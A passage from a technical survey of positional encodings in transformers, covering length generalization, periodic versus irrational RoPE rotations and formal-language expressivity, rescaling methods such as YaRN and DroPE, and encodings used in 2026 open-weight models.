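Han and colleagues trained models on this task. The transfer score is zero for every encoding, but at length 60 a two-layer ALiBi model reached 0.84 accuracy. RoPE reached 0.43, NoPE 0.34, and the two absolute encodings about 0.27. So the encoding matters even when content identifies the target, presumably because the first step still depends on position.

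A model cannot use this route when tokens repeat. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained models to copy sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested them on sequences of 50. The models copied perfectly when all the tokens were different, but failed when the sequences contained only two kinds of token. They used learned absolute encodings, but training examples appeared at random places in the window, so every position vector received training.

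Zhou and colleagues conjecture that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs when a short program in RASP-L solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language based on the operations of a transformer. Its programs can compare two positions or step to a neighboring one, but they can't do arithmetic on positions. An induction head is easy to write in RASP-L, but a rule that looks back by half the input's length is not.

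According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), an extended induction mechanism can find what followed the first of several occurrences of a token, and theory predicts that this carries over to longer inputs. The same theory predicts that finding what followed the last occurrence will not carry over.

Long runs of one letter are even harder to copy. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that leading language models copy random strings almost perfectly but often write too many or too few letters when a string contains long runs. They proved that for NoPE, and for one way of computing ALiBi, rounding eventually makes the model insensitive to the length of a run. A rounded total stops changing after the same number has been added enough times, so one more letter doesn't change the prediction, and a model that is still copying never stops. The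 proof guarantees this only after at least 2^p letters per layer at p bits of precision, which is 65,536 at 16 bits, so it may not explain failures on shorter runs. In their experiments, small models with RoPE, sinusoidal encodings or ALiBi failed on strings with long runs even within the training range.

Guo and colleagues give every token an address that the model can match like content. In the first layer, rotations act on the values instead of the queries and keys, and they record each token's distance from the marker that starts its segment. Each rotation has a small prime period and stores only the remainder when that distance is divided by the period. With periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13, the token 100 places after the marker gets the remainders 0, 2, 1 and 9. Together, the four remainders distinguish 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 distances. The second layer looks up the source token whose address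 comes next, so the distance between the source and the copy no longer matters. Models trained this way copied almost perfectly up to a length of about 5,000 tokens, well beyond their training inputs. Just past that length, accuracy on random and moderately repetitive strings dropped sharply.

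## Periodic and non-periodic rotations and the languages they recognize

The addresses that Guo and colleagues use for copying depend on rotations that repeat exactly after 5, 7, 11 or 13 positions. RoPE's usual rotations come close to repeating but never repeat exactly. This difference affects which rules a transformer can follow at every input length.

### Angles that repeat and angles that don't

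Suppose a rotation turns by 120° per position. After three positions it is back where it started, so there are only three different matrices, and a shift by 4 has the same matrix as a shift by 1. In general, turning by a/m of a full turn per position (in lowest terms) gives m matrices, which form a finite cyclic group and combine like the hours on a clock.

RoPE's standard schedule rotates each pair of coordinates by an irrational fraction of a full turn per position, because the angles in radians are roots of rational numbers and π is transcendental. Different shifts therefore always have different rotation matrices.

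*Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ideal rotations from the rounded ones a program produces. If a program stores 120° as 2.094 radians, the angle is too small by 0.0004 radians. At position 1,000 the error is about 23°, and it keeps growing with position, so the computed rotations don't repeat every three positions. A program can avoid this by storing the m matrices in a table and looking up the position's remainder after division by m. The entries may be slightly wrong, but they repeat exactly. Some existing variants of RoPE are periodic in this sense, including Resonance RoPE, which rounds the number of positions in each full turn to a whole number. Pairs that take 6.28 and 62.8 positions for a full turn would then take 6 and 63, and together they would repeat every 126 positions.

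Rounding doesn't make an irrational rotation periodic, even though it leaves only finitely many matrices. If the rounded matrices repeated every p positions, then positions 0, p, 2p and so on would all round to the same matrix. But p steps also turn by an irrational fraction of a circle, and the multiples of such an angle come arbitrarily close to every point on the circle, including points that round differently. This argument assumes the program computes the angle exactly and rounds only the resulting matrix.

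### Three tests on a string

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet. For example, (aa)\* is the set of strings of an even number of a's, and "contains ab" is the set of strings in which a b directly follows at least one a. A model recognizes a language if it correctly decides, for strings of every length, whether they belong to it.

Past temporal logic describes languages with formulas that are true or false at each position and look only to the left. A formula can check the letter at a position and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Three further operators matter here:

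- P φ ("earlier"): φ is true at some earlier position.
- Y φ ("previous position"): φ is true at the position just before.
- MOD(r, m): the position leaves remainder r when divided by m.

A string belongs to the language if the formula is true at the position just after the string's end. The formula P(b and Y a) defines the language of strings that contain ab. For strings of a's, MOD(1, 2) defines (aa)\*, since the position after an even number of letters is odd.

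If the alphabet has only a and b, the formula P(b and P a) expresses "contains ab" without Y, because any string with an a and a later b must have an a immediately followed by a b. The formula fails with a third letter, since "acb" satisfies it but doesn't contain ab.

### What periodic rotations can recognize

Jerad and colleagues study transformers that round every number to a fixed finite set and use the same weights at every length. Li and Cotterell had shown that the NoPE versions of these models recognize exactly the languages definable with P. Jerad and colleagues prove that periodic RoPE adds exactly the MOD tests. Periodic sinusoidal encodings add the same tests, so the two encodings let the models recognize the same languages, even though one is relative and the other absolute.

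One half of the proof translates the transformer into logic. Let M be the number of positions after which all the rotations repeat together. Each rotation matrix then depends only on the position's remainder modulo M, which MOD tests can express. A logit depends on two positions, but tests on single positions are enough. For example, the offset is even exactly when both positions are even or both are odd. The rest of the model takes only finitely many values, which formulas with P can already describe.

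The other half builds an attention head that computes MOD(r, m), using the start token at position 0 as a fixed reference. The head's logit with the start token is C·cos(2π(i − r)/m) at position i, where C is a constant. Its logit with every other token is a constant between the highest value of this cosine term and the next highest. For MOD(1, 3), the logits are:

| Position i | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
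| Start token | −C/2 | −C/2 | C | −C/2 |
| Every other token | C/4 | C/4 | C/4 | C/4 |

If C is large enough for e^(−3C/4) to round to zero, the start token receives all the attention at position 4 and none at the other three. The output then equals the truth value of the test if the start token has value 1 and all other tokens have value 0. The construction computes P separately, in coordinates that don't rotate.

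Jerad and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain attention sinks, the tendency of language models to attend heavily to the first token. However, their example is Gemma 7B, which uses ordinary RoPE, so this construction doesn't apply to it directly.

Periodic RoPE can't recognize "contains ab" over an alphabet of three or more letters. Its rotations are the same at offsets 1 and M + 1, so they can't single out the previous position in a long string. The formal proof uses automata, machines that move between a finite number of states as they read a string. A language is definable with P and MOD if and only if, for some block length k, its smallest automaton never returns to a state it has left when it reads k letters at a time. For (aa)\*, k = 2 works, because every pair of a's leaves the state unchanged. For "contains ab", no k works, because a block of a's moves the automaton from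 its starting state to one where the next b would complete "ab", and a block of c's returns it to the starting state.

Parity, the set of bit strings with an even number of 1s, fails the same test. A block with a single 1 moves the automaton from "even" to "odd", and another such block moves it back. MOD counts positions, but parity requires counting 1s, which can be anywhere. Rotations whose angles depend on the tokens can count them.

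### How far back a conventional head can look

With an irrational angle, a head can single out the token k places back, but only in sequences up to a certain length. Suppose one pair of dimensions rotates by g radians per position, and the target token has a logit of C. A token n places from the target has a logit of C·cos(gn), which is always lower than C. But because the rotation is almost periodic, some tokens have logits very close to C.

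This construction gives the target an attention weight of exactly 1 only if the target's lead is large enough for the exponential of every other token to round to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, that takes a lead of about 104. The table shows how large C must be when g = 1.

| Distance from the target | Target's lead, as a fraction of C | C needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.040 | 2,600 |
| 25 | 0.0088 | 12,000 |
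| 44 | 0.00016 | 660,000 |
| 710 | 0.0000000018 | 57 billion |

Increasing C eventually stops helping because of rounding. The cosine of 710 rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the cosine of 44 does the same in the common 16-bit formats. The competing token then ties with the target for every value of C.

Jerad and colleagues define a head's certified range as the length up to which the target keeps a sufficient lead. Up to that length, a model with some unrotated coordinates can compute Y, and with it every formula built from P and Y. For any given range, some choice of precision and C achieves it, but no single choice works at every length.

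This is a limit on what one pair can guarantee, and trained heads may do better. They can combine many pairs and can often give the right output with far less than all their attention on the target. A slower pair alone wouldn't solve the problem, because at 0.01 radians per position the target leads the next token by only 0.00005·C. Which languages conventional RoPE recognizes at all lengths is an open question.

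### Trained to length 40, tested to 500

To test both accounts, Jerad and colleagues trained five-layer transformers on strings of at most 40 letters and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. They ran each configuration 15 times, with five random seeds at each of three learning rates. The table shows the best results for (aa)\* and for (ab)\*, the language of strings that repeat "ab". Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The longest perfect length is the length up to which a model made no mistakes.

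| Encoding | (aa)\* accuracy | (aa)\* longest perfect length | (ab)\* accuracy | (ab)\* longest perfect length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 50% | 41 | 96% | 96 |
| Periodic RoPE | 100% | 500 | 100% | 500 |
| Periodic sinusoidal | 50% | 41 | 50% | 44 |
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 51% | 48 | 74% | 96 |

Periodic RoPE solved both languages, but the experimenters had built the required period into its schedule. The result therefore shows that training can use a suitable period, but not that it would find one. With conventional RoPE, no base from 10^(−12) to 10^12 produced a model that was perfect beyond length 98 on either language.

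Periodic sinusoidal encodings failed, although the theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist. Jerad and colleagues suggest that later layers may overwrite the position vectors that the model adds to its token vectors. RoPE avoids this because it rotates the queries and keys in every layer. Jerad and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The next table gives the average longest perfect length for three languages that don't need modular tests.

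| Language | NoPE | RoPE, base 10,000 | RoPE, range over seven bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with a | 50.8 | 45.5 | 45.5–99.8 |
| Starts with a | 470.5 | 146.9 | 146.9–402.9 |
| Contains ab | 92.9 | 49.8 | 46.1–61.9 |

Recognizing the last letter requires only the previous position, and RoPE beat NoPE at six of the seven bases, which supports the idea that RoPE provides a bounded form of Y. The exception was the original base of 10,000, where RoPE did worse than NoPE on all three languages.

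Recognizing the first letter requires distant context, and RoPE did worse than NoPE on this task at every base. The RoPE models rotated all their coordinates, whereas the proofs leave some unrotated to compute P. Jerad and colleagues expect that doing the same in the models would help.

The result for "contains ab" is harder to interpret because NoPE can express this language over two letters but not over three, and the paper specifies only that the alphabet has more than one letter.

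### Programs that count

C-RASP, a small programming language, provides the best-tested link between what a transformer can express and what it learns to do on longer inputs. Its programs count how many positions so far satisfy a condition, then compare the counts. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* adds tests that are periodic in the position, and relations between positions that depend only on their offset and hold only within a fixed distance. A program for "contains ab" uses such a relation to count the a's in the position just before each b, marks the b if the count is 1, and accepts if it marks at least one b.

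The paper analyzes an idealized learner that fits all inputs up to length n/2 with nearly the simplest possible transformer. The measure of complexity includes the number of layers, the size of the weights, the numerical precision, and how much the position vectors draw attention to distant tokens. If a positional C-RASP program solves the task, then for large enough n, the learner's transformer is correct at every length up to n. This guarantee covers learned absolute encodings if the examples appear at varying places in the window. It also covers NoPE when the program uses no positional information.

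The paper's experiments used ordinary training on 17 regular languages, with strings of length up to 50 for training and up to 150 for testing. Thirteen of the languages have positional C-RASP programs, and the other four provably have none. The trained models generalized to the longer strings on all 13 and failed on the other four, which include parity and the language of strings over a, b and e whose last letter other than e is b. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?*, the lack of a program for tasks like this last one explains why transformers keep making occasional errors on flip-flop tasks.

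C-RASP is more powerful than the logic of Jerad and colleagues because it can refer to the previous position at every length and because its exact counts let it check whether a string contains more a's than b's. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves that C-RASP without positional information corresponds exactly to NoPE transformers that round everything except the sums inside attention, and that each extra layer adds expressive power. Jerad and colleagues round those sums too, which prevents unlimited counting.

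The same paper extends C-RASP to ALiBi and RoPE. At large enough distances, ALiBi's penalty makes the exponential of a logit round to zero, so each head attends to only a finite window, which repeated use of Y can describe. If logits before the penalty never exceed 10 and the smallest positive number is 2^(−24), the window is about 55 tokens at a slope of 1/2 and about 7,000 at a slope of 1/256. For RoPE, the proof assumes that the angles are rational multiples of π, which excludes the standard schedule. Under this assumption, the rotations are periodic, so MOD tests can describe them.

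Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, use the framework to study models that write out intermediate steps before answering. They prove that if a positional C-RASP program can generate the steps from a fixed alphabet, the problem is in TC⁰, the class that bounds standard transformers without such steps. Writing out steps therefore does not guarantee length generalization on harder problems, such as composing permutations of five objects (which is harder under the usual conjecture). They expect RoPE and ALiBi models to fail in the same way, citing results by Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, though for RoPE this again assumes rational angles.

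### How long the training inputs must be

The C-RASP guarantee applies only "once n is large enough". *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of a C-RASP program, even for programs of depth two. Such an algorithm could be used to check whether a program accepts at least one string, by testing every string up to the computed length. But a C-RASP program can encode a polynomial equation so that it accepts a string only if the equation has a whole-number solution, and no algorithm can decide that for all equations. For NoPE transformers that round every computed value, a sufficient length is computable, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the program. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces this to a polynomial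 by measuring the length of the strings in compressed form.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (October 2026) also considers the number of training strings. For fully rounded NoPE transformers, it gives a length C such that two models that agree on all strings up to length C agree on every string. An automaton that compares the two models never returns to a state it has left, so if the models disagree on any string, they disagree on one of length at most C.

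However, a random training string may not reveal it. In the worst case, the string must trigger C changes of state, and each letter triggers the next change with probability 1/s, where s is the size of the alphabet. The number of training strings needed is inversely proportional to the chance that a string triggers all C changes. With two letters and C = 15, that chance is 1 in 32,768 for strings of length 15, about 2% for length 20 and 57% for length 30. Doubling the length from 15 to 30 therefore reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of almost 19,000. In the paper's experiments, too, training on fewer but longer strings was sometimes a better use of a fixed number of tokens. But for a language model with tens of thousands of possible tokens, the formulas for C give lengths far beyond any real input.

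### How many weight settings solve the task

A task can have a solution that is correct at every length but occupies so little of the space of possible weights that training misses it. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, measure the solution's share of this space as the fraction of weight settings, within fixed bounds, that are correct on every input of length n. They derive how this fraction shrinks with n for one-layer transformers whose logits they multiply by log n. They then train the models on lengths up to 51 and test them at ten times that length.

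| Task | Positional information | Exact-solution volume | Accuracy on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | j and j² | constant | 100% |
| More 1s than 0s | none | 1/(n log n) | 82.6% |
| More 1s than 0s | sin j and cos j | 1/(n³ log n) | 87.5% |
| Bit at a given position | j and j² | 1/n³ | 59.6% |
| Bit at a given position, redesigned | normalized | 1/n | 85.1% |

In the fourth row, the last token names a position k, and the head must attend to it. The logit at position k + Δ exceeds the logit at k by

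Δ·(2χk² + ℓk + φ) + Δ²·(χk + δ)

where χ, ℓ, φ and δ are combinations of the learned weights. For the logit to peak at k, the first bracket must stay near zero and the second must be negative. Since k can be as large as n, χ must be within about 1/n² of zero and ℓ within about 1/n. Random weights meet both conditions with a probability proportional to 1/n³. Zhu and Chiang redesigned the model so that the error from the k² term no longer grows with length, which raised accuracy from 59.6% to 85.1%. This is good evidence that the analysis had found a real cause of the failure.

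Volume doesn't always predict the result of training. Adding sinusoidal position vectors to the counting task makes the volume shrink much faster, but accuracy was slightly higher with them. Gradient descent doesn't choose weights uniformly at random, so a small set of solutions may still be easy to reach.

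## Length generalization in trained language models

Press and colleagues found in 2021 that ALiBi keeps perplexity low on text far longer than the training segments, while the sinusoidal encoding's perplexity rises steeply. In 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained small transformers on short examples of tasks such as copying, addition and sorting, then counted exactly correct answers on longer examples. NoPE matched or beat an absolute encoding, T5's biases, ALiBi and RoPE. The two results are compatible because one measures perplexity and the other measures exact answers. Later experiments have narrowed the scope of both findings.

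### ALiBi and NoPE in later tests

ALiBi's low perplexity is weak evidence that a model uses distant text, since most ALiBi heads attend only to a short window. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) trained language models with half a billion parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text. They hid several items in texts twice as long as the training inputs and asked for the item stored under one key. The ALiBi and RoPE models never found it. The NoPE model found it 36% of the time, so NoPE's advantage isn't confined to small synthetic tasks.

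However, NoPE's perplexity was worse than RoPE's throughout training. Gelberg and colleagues trace this to the start of training, when all token vectors are nearly the same. In the extreme case, where the input repeats a single token, a NoPE model computes the same logit for every visible key, so each head spreads its attention evenly and the gradients of the query and key matrices are zero. RoPE's rotations distinguish positions even when the tokens are identical. Gelberg and colleagues proved that when the token vectors start out nearly equal, a NoPE model's bias toward particular positions, and the gradients that could strengthen it, start out small in every layer. This makes NoPE slow to learn such a bias, even though it can represent one.

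### Nine encodings on the same tasks

The broadest recent comparison is the October 2026 study by Altabaa and colleagues. They compared nine encodings: NoPE, NoPE with an added start token, sinusoidal vectors, RoPE, a rescaled version of RoPE called YaRN, ALiBi, T5's biases, and two relative encodings with learned vectors. They used models of three sizes, from two layers with 64 coordinates to eight layers with 256, and trained them on inputs no larger than size 32.

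At least one model stayed above 90% up to size 256 on 6 of the 16 kinds of task in the main count. These included finding the majority bit and combining a few fixed positions. No model did so on binary addition, the graph problems or the parity of a bit string. The parity result isn't informative about encodings, because the models couldn't learn parity even at the training sizes.

No encoding was best throughout:

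- Sinusoidal vectors carried over when the last token named a position and the model had to output the symbol there. The named position was always among the first 20, so longer inputs added only tokens that no question asked about.
- Relative encodings carried over on a one-step induction task, in which the model finds the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol after it. Five of the 27 combinations of size and encoding succeeded.
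- NoPE with a start token was the only encoding that carried over for nested brackets of one type with unlimited depth, and only in one of five runs at one model size.

These results fit what each task requires. One task names an absolute position, the induction task includes a step to a neighboring token, and the task with one type of bracket only requires counting. NoPE therefore came first in the 2023 comparison partly because of the choice of tasks.

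It is unclear how far such results apply to large models. Altabaa and colleagues tested five pretrained language models, including GPT-5, on the same kinds of task without letting them write out their reasoning. None reached 90% on the majority task at 128 bits, although small models trained for that task solved it at 256 bits. With reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at size 128.

### New distances inside a familiar window

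In longer inputs, unfamiliar positions and unfamiliar distances between related tokens usually appear together. Nevermann and Gros separated them with a delayed-copying test, on which NoPE did best and RoPE worst. The encoding also had a strong effect on a second task, in which the model copied only the even numbers among the ten tokens.

They also varied the range of delays used in training, from 0–5 to 0–50. Models trained on a wider range could handle longer delays, but how far they generalized beyond that range grew more slowly than the range itself.

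The encodings also differed when one model learned both tasks, with full copying at delays of 15 to 25 and selective copying at delays of 45 to 55. NoPE and ALiBi models could partly use what they had learned from selective copying to do full copying at delays near 45 to 55, but they became less accurate at some delays they had trained on. RoPE models transferred little between the tasks and kept their accuracy at the trained delays. They seem to learn each task's distances more separately, which would protect old skills but also limit generalization, though the experiment doesn't examine the mechanism.

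### Random positions during training

Another approach keeps the encoding and changes the position numbers. In 2023, Ruoss and colleagues proposed drawing N different whole numbers from a much larger range, 1 to L, for each training input of N tokens, and using them in sorted order as the positions. A 20-token input might have positions 14, 61, 95 and so on. Training then covers large positions and offsets without long inputs. However, inputs still can't be longer than L tokens, and the model needs more training.

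In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) draw real numbers instead. During training, they take one uniform random number between 0 and 1 for each token, sort the numbers and multiply them by 1,000. At test time, the positions are evenly spaced over the same range, so they are closer together in longer inputs. This requires an encoding defined for fractional positions, as every one-parameter group is, so the integer powers W^n of a single matrix aren't enough.

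Suppose the training inputs have 20 tokens and a test input has 40. Neighboring tokens in the test input are 25 units apart, compared with an average of about 48 in training. About 40% of the training gaps are smaller than 25, but few training inputs have nearly all their gaps that small.

On a copying task, sinusoidal vectors with random positions gave about 80% exact accuracy at twice the training length, while NoPE fell to about 20% at 1.5 times that length. RoPE with random positions averaged 83.7% on unseen lengths. Drawing the training positions from a normal distribution while keeping the test positions evenly spaced reduced this to zero. Spacing the test positions to match the normal distribution brought it back to 81.9%. The training positions therefore have to cover the right range and also match the density of the test positions.

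The language-model results are much weaker. Shimizu and colleagues trained models with around 100 million parameters and split the questions in seven benchmarks by length. On questions longer than the training context window, random positions raised average accuracy from 34.5% to 35.8%. Most of that gain came from two benchmarks whose questions have only two possible answers. On one of them, WinoGrande, accuracy rose from 46.2% to 50.2%, about chance level. The windows were short, between 13 and 439 tokens, so this experiment doesn't test the use of distant context.

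### Rescaling the generator

Random positions have to be part of training. Position interpolation, proposed by Chen and colleagues in 2023, adapts an existing RoPE model by dividing every position by an extension factor s. To extend a model from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, s is 4. In terms of the generator L, this replaces L with L/s:

A′(t) = exp(tL/s) = A(t/s)

The new matrices still form a one-parameter group, with A′(a)A′(b) = A′(a + b), and the logit still depends on positions only through the offset. Every angle stays within its trained range, because offset 16,384 now turns a vector as far as offset 4,096 did before.

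The change affects nearby tokens. For example, if a head attends to the previous token using a single pair with a frequency of 1 radian per token, its kernel is cos(t − 1). With s = 4, the kernel becomes cos(t/4 − 1).

| Offset t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.42 | −0.99 |
| After | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The head now attends most to the token four places back. Further training can return the peak to offset 1, but its lead over its neighbors has dropped from 0.46 to 0.03. This pair would need about 15 times the amplitude to separate neighboring tokens as clearly as before.

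Wu and colleagues conclude that interpolation, which stretches the kernel, helps when dependencies in longer text are approximately enlarged copies of those in training, and can fail when dependencies keep a fixed length. They find that natural language is approximately self-similar across distances, which would explain why interpolation works as well as it does. Some dependencies, such as a word's link to its immediate neighbor, still keep a fixed length.

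NTK scaling and YaRN reduce the damage to nearby offsets by scaling each rotating pair by its own factor γ_m, so that frequency ω_m becomes γ_mω_m. In NTK scaling, the factors are

γ_m = (1/s)^(2m/(d−2))

The fastest pair (m = 0) keeps its frequency, and the slowest pair's frequency falls by a factor of s. This is the same as raising RoPE's base, from 10,000 to about 40,900 for s = 4 and d = 128. YaRN also leaves the fastest pairs almost unchanged and divides the slowest frequencies by s, with a gradual transition in between.

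These encodings also obey the group law, because each pair still rotates at a constant speed, but they no longer satisfy A′(t) = A(t/s). With s = 4, a token at offset 4 has the fast angles of offset 4 and the slow angles of offset 1. Each of these angles occurred in training, but never in that combination.

### Rescaling and stored keys

When a RoPE model generates text, it usually stores each key after rotating it. This works if s is fixed in advance. Some versions increase s as the text grows, to avoid blurring short texts unnecessarily, and then the stored keys no longer match new queries. If s was s₁ when the model stored the key at position j, and is s₂ when it computes the query at position i, the matrix between them is

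exp((i/s₂ − j/s₁)L)

This is a function of i − j only if s₁ = s₂. Suppose a model trained on 4,000 tokens stores the key at position 4,000 with s = 1. At position 5,000 it uses s = 1.25, so the query gets the angle that belonged to position 4,000, and the token 1,000 places back appears to be at offset zero.

Storing the keys before rotation and rotating them again at each step corrects these angles but takes extra computation. The result still differs from what the model would compute from scratch, because in every layer after the first, the stored keys come from activations computed with the old value of s. The evenly spaced positions of Shimizu and colleagues have the same problem, since each token beyond the training length changes the positions of all the others.

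### Removing the encoding after training

As s increases, exp(tL/s) approaches the identity matrix, which is equivalent to NoPE. Gelberg and colleagues' method, DroPE, switches to NoPE directly. It trains a model with RoPE, removes the rotations from every layer, and briefly continues training at the original length. The method aims to combine RoPE's faster learning early in training with NoPE's behavior on longer inputs.

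They argue that rescaling can't achieve this without training on long text. With a base of 10,000 and 64 coordinates per head, 11 of the 32 pairs don't complete a turn within 2,048 tokens. A longer input rotates these pairs to new angles unless their speeds are divided by the full factor s. But heads that match tokens by content rely mainly on the slow pairs, and slowing those pairs changes the logits most at large offsets. In a small Qwen model, YaRN barely changed the average attention of a positional head but noticeably shifted the attention of a content-matching head.

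On longer inputs, YaRN behaved much like cutting off the older text, in that both kept perplexity steady but failed to retrieve information from far back. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of the half-billion-parameter models at twice the training length.

| Model | Items under several keys | Item under one of many keys | All items under one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
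| RoPE, position interpolation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE, NTK scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| RoPE, YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| NoPE | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| NoPE layers mixed with windowed RoPE layers | 5.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

DroPE scored highest on all three tasks but still failed more often than not. It used the same 16 billion training tokens as the others, with rotations removed for the last 2 billion, and matched RoPE's perplexity at the training length. Position interpolation scored zero even though it kept every angle within the trained range. This fits the argument in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* that unfamiliar angles are not enough to explain failures on long text.

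Gelberg and colleagues also applied DroPE to existing models. SmolLM, with 360 million parameters and a context window of 2,048 tokens, found a hidden item in long text 74.9% of the time with DroPE, 48.3% with YaRN and never with its original encoding. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters averaged 26.1 on three long-text tasks with DroPE, 21.9 with NTK scaling and 20.0 unchanged.

These comparisons give DroPE an advantage because the converted models had additional training, between 30 and 120 billion tokens for SmolLM and 20 billion for Llama 2, while the rescaled models had none. Chen and colleagues intended position interpolation to be followed by brief training on longer text. The experiments therefore show that DroPE works better when no long training text is available, but not that it works better than rescaling followed by training on long text.

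### Does RoPE fail at every sufficiently long context?

Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that RoPE has limits that rescaling can't remove. They prove that as the context grows, a head becomes as likely to favor a much more distant position as a nearby one. If the head prefers one key to another at some position, the chance that it reverses this preference at another position approaches one half. Moving a key, or replacing it with a different one, can also leave the logit exactly the same.

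The argument assumes fixed query and key vectors and a random offset. In a long context, a coordinate pair that has rotated many times is about equally likely to be at any angle, so its cosine averages zero. The sum of many such cosines is approximately normal with mean zero. The difference between two keys' logits is also such a sum, so it is positive about half the time.

According to *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, a follow-up that shares two authors with this paper, the normal approximation assumes that no single frequency has a dominant amplitude. Estimating failure at a given length also requires assumptions about how regular the amplitudes are. For the reversal estimate, Du and colleagues compare a key with a hypothetical one that has the same amplitudes but perfectly aligned phases.

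Trained models may not meet these assumptions. In *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026) found a band of dimensions with unusually large values in several models. Replacing the rotations slower than this band with NoPE at test time had little effect on performance.

The theorem also describes a limit that current context lengths may not approach. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000. In a head with 128 coordinates, the fastest coordinate pair makes more than 5,200 turns in 32,768 tokens, while the slowest completes about 1% of one turn. The slowest pair would need about 2.6 million tokens for a full turn. A preference that depends on the slowest pairs is therefore stable over tens of thousands of tokens.

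*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* therefore treats the fast pairs separately and allows unequal amplitudes. Let U be the square root of the sum of the fast pairs' squared amplitudes in the difference between two logits. Over random offsets, the fast part of this difference is roughly normal with variance U²/2. If the slow pairs contribute a constant μ > 0, the chance that the fast part reverses the order of the two logits is about Φ(−√2·μ/U), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

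| U, with μ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reversal | 0.2% | 8% | 24% | 44% |

Weakening the fast pairs protects the preference but makes neighboring positions harder to tell apart. Moving a key by one place changes a pair's contribution by at most the pair's amplitude times its frequency, which is tiny for the slow pairs. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, at least one of the two problems must occur for two given keys beyond some context length.

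The choice of base involves the same tension. Du and colleagues prove that a larger base makes a head better at distinguishing tokens but worse at distinguishing positions. In experiments by Oka and colleagues, a larger base improved performance within the training length but worsened it on longer inputs. Setting the base equal to the training length improved performance on those inputs.

A model has many heads and layers, so a failure in one logit need not produce a wrong answer. Du and colleagues report that, in their experiments, multiple heads and layers were not enough to overcome the limits. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* tested this indirectly by strengthening, weakening or freezing the fast pairs in a few heads of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without retraining. Accuracy improved in about 64% of 49 task settings, by up to 20 points for Qwen and 25 for Llama.

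Some improvement would appear by chance, because the paper reports the best of several adjustments for each setting, and many settings had only 25 questions. Llama's 25-point gain was three more correct answers out of 12. Doubling the fast pairs' strength in 5% of Llama's heads also cut its accuracy on an easy retrieval task from 83% to 5%, while Qwen's went from 96% to 97%. The fast pairs clearly matter, but the experiment doesn't establish that reversals cause the models' errors on long texts.

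*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on the attention sink, the token that absorbs attention when a head has nothing to retrieve. Within the training length, queries and keys form two tight clusters pointing in opposite directions, so most of their dot products are negative. The sink's key has a small norm, so its dot product with the query is close to zero, which is the highest score unless another key matches the query. On long inputs, the rotations spread the clusters until they overlap. Unrelated keys then score above the sink and receive attention that should have gone to it.

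### What open-weight models use in 2026

Most open-weight language models since 2022 have used RoPE, according to the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (August 2026). BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, is an exception. The name RoPE alone doesn't specify an encoding, because the base, the number of rotated coordinates, the rescaling and the training length all affect how the model behaves.

DeepSeek's models, the LongCat family and GLM-5 rotate only some of the coordinates in each head. LongCat-Flash, for example, rotates 64 and leaves 128 unrotated. It uses a base of 10 million and a maximum of about 131,000 positions. The matrix A(t) consists of rotations in one block and the identity in another, so the logit is a rotary term plus a term that depends on content alone.

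The survey gives a practical reason for the split, which is compatibility with sparse attention or with multi-head latent attention. The latter saves memory by storing a short vector c for each token in place of its full key Uc, where U is a learned matrix. Without rotations, the logit is

qᵀUc = (Uᵀq)ᵀc

The model can therefore compute Uᵀq once and compare it with every stored vector. With a rotation, the logit is qᵀA(t)Uc, so the matrix between q and c changes with the offset. Rotating only a small, separate set of coordinates keeps this saving for the rest. The purpose is to save computation, not to improve performance on long text, though the unrotated coordinates do provide a content term whose sign doesn't change with distance.

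Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has no explicit positional encoding in its ordinary attention layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes the released model as having 2.8 trillion parameters, a context window of a million tokens and 93 layers. Of these layers, 24 use multi-head latent attention and 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention with a fixed-size state. The recurrent layers supply information about order through their gates and decay, and the attention layers can match content at any distance without a positional penalty or rotation.

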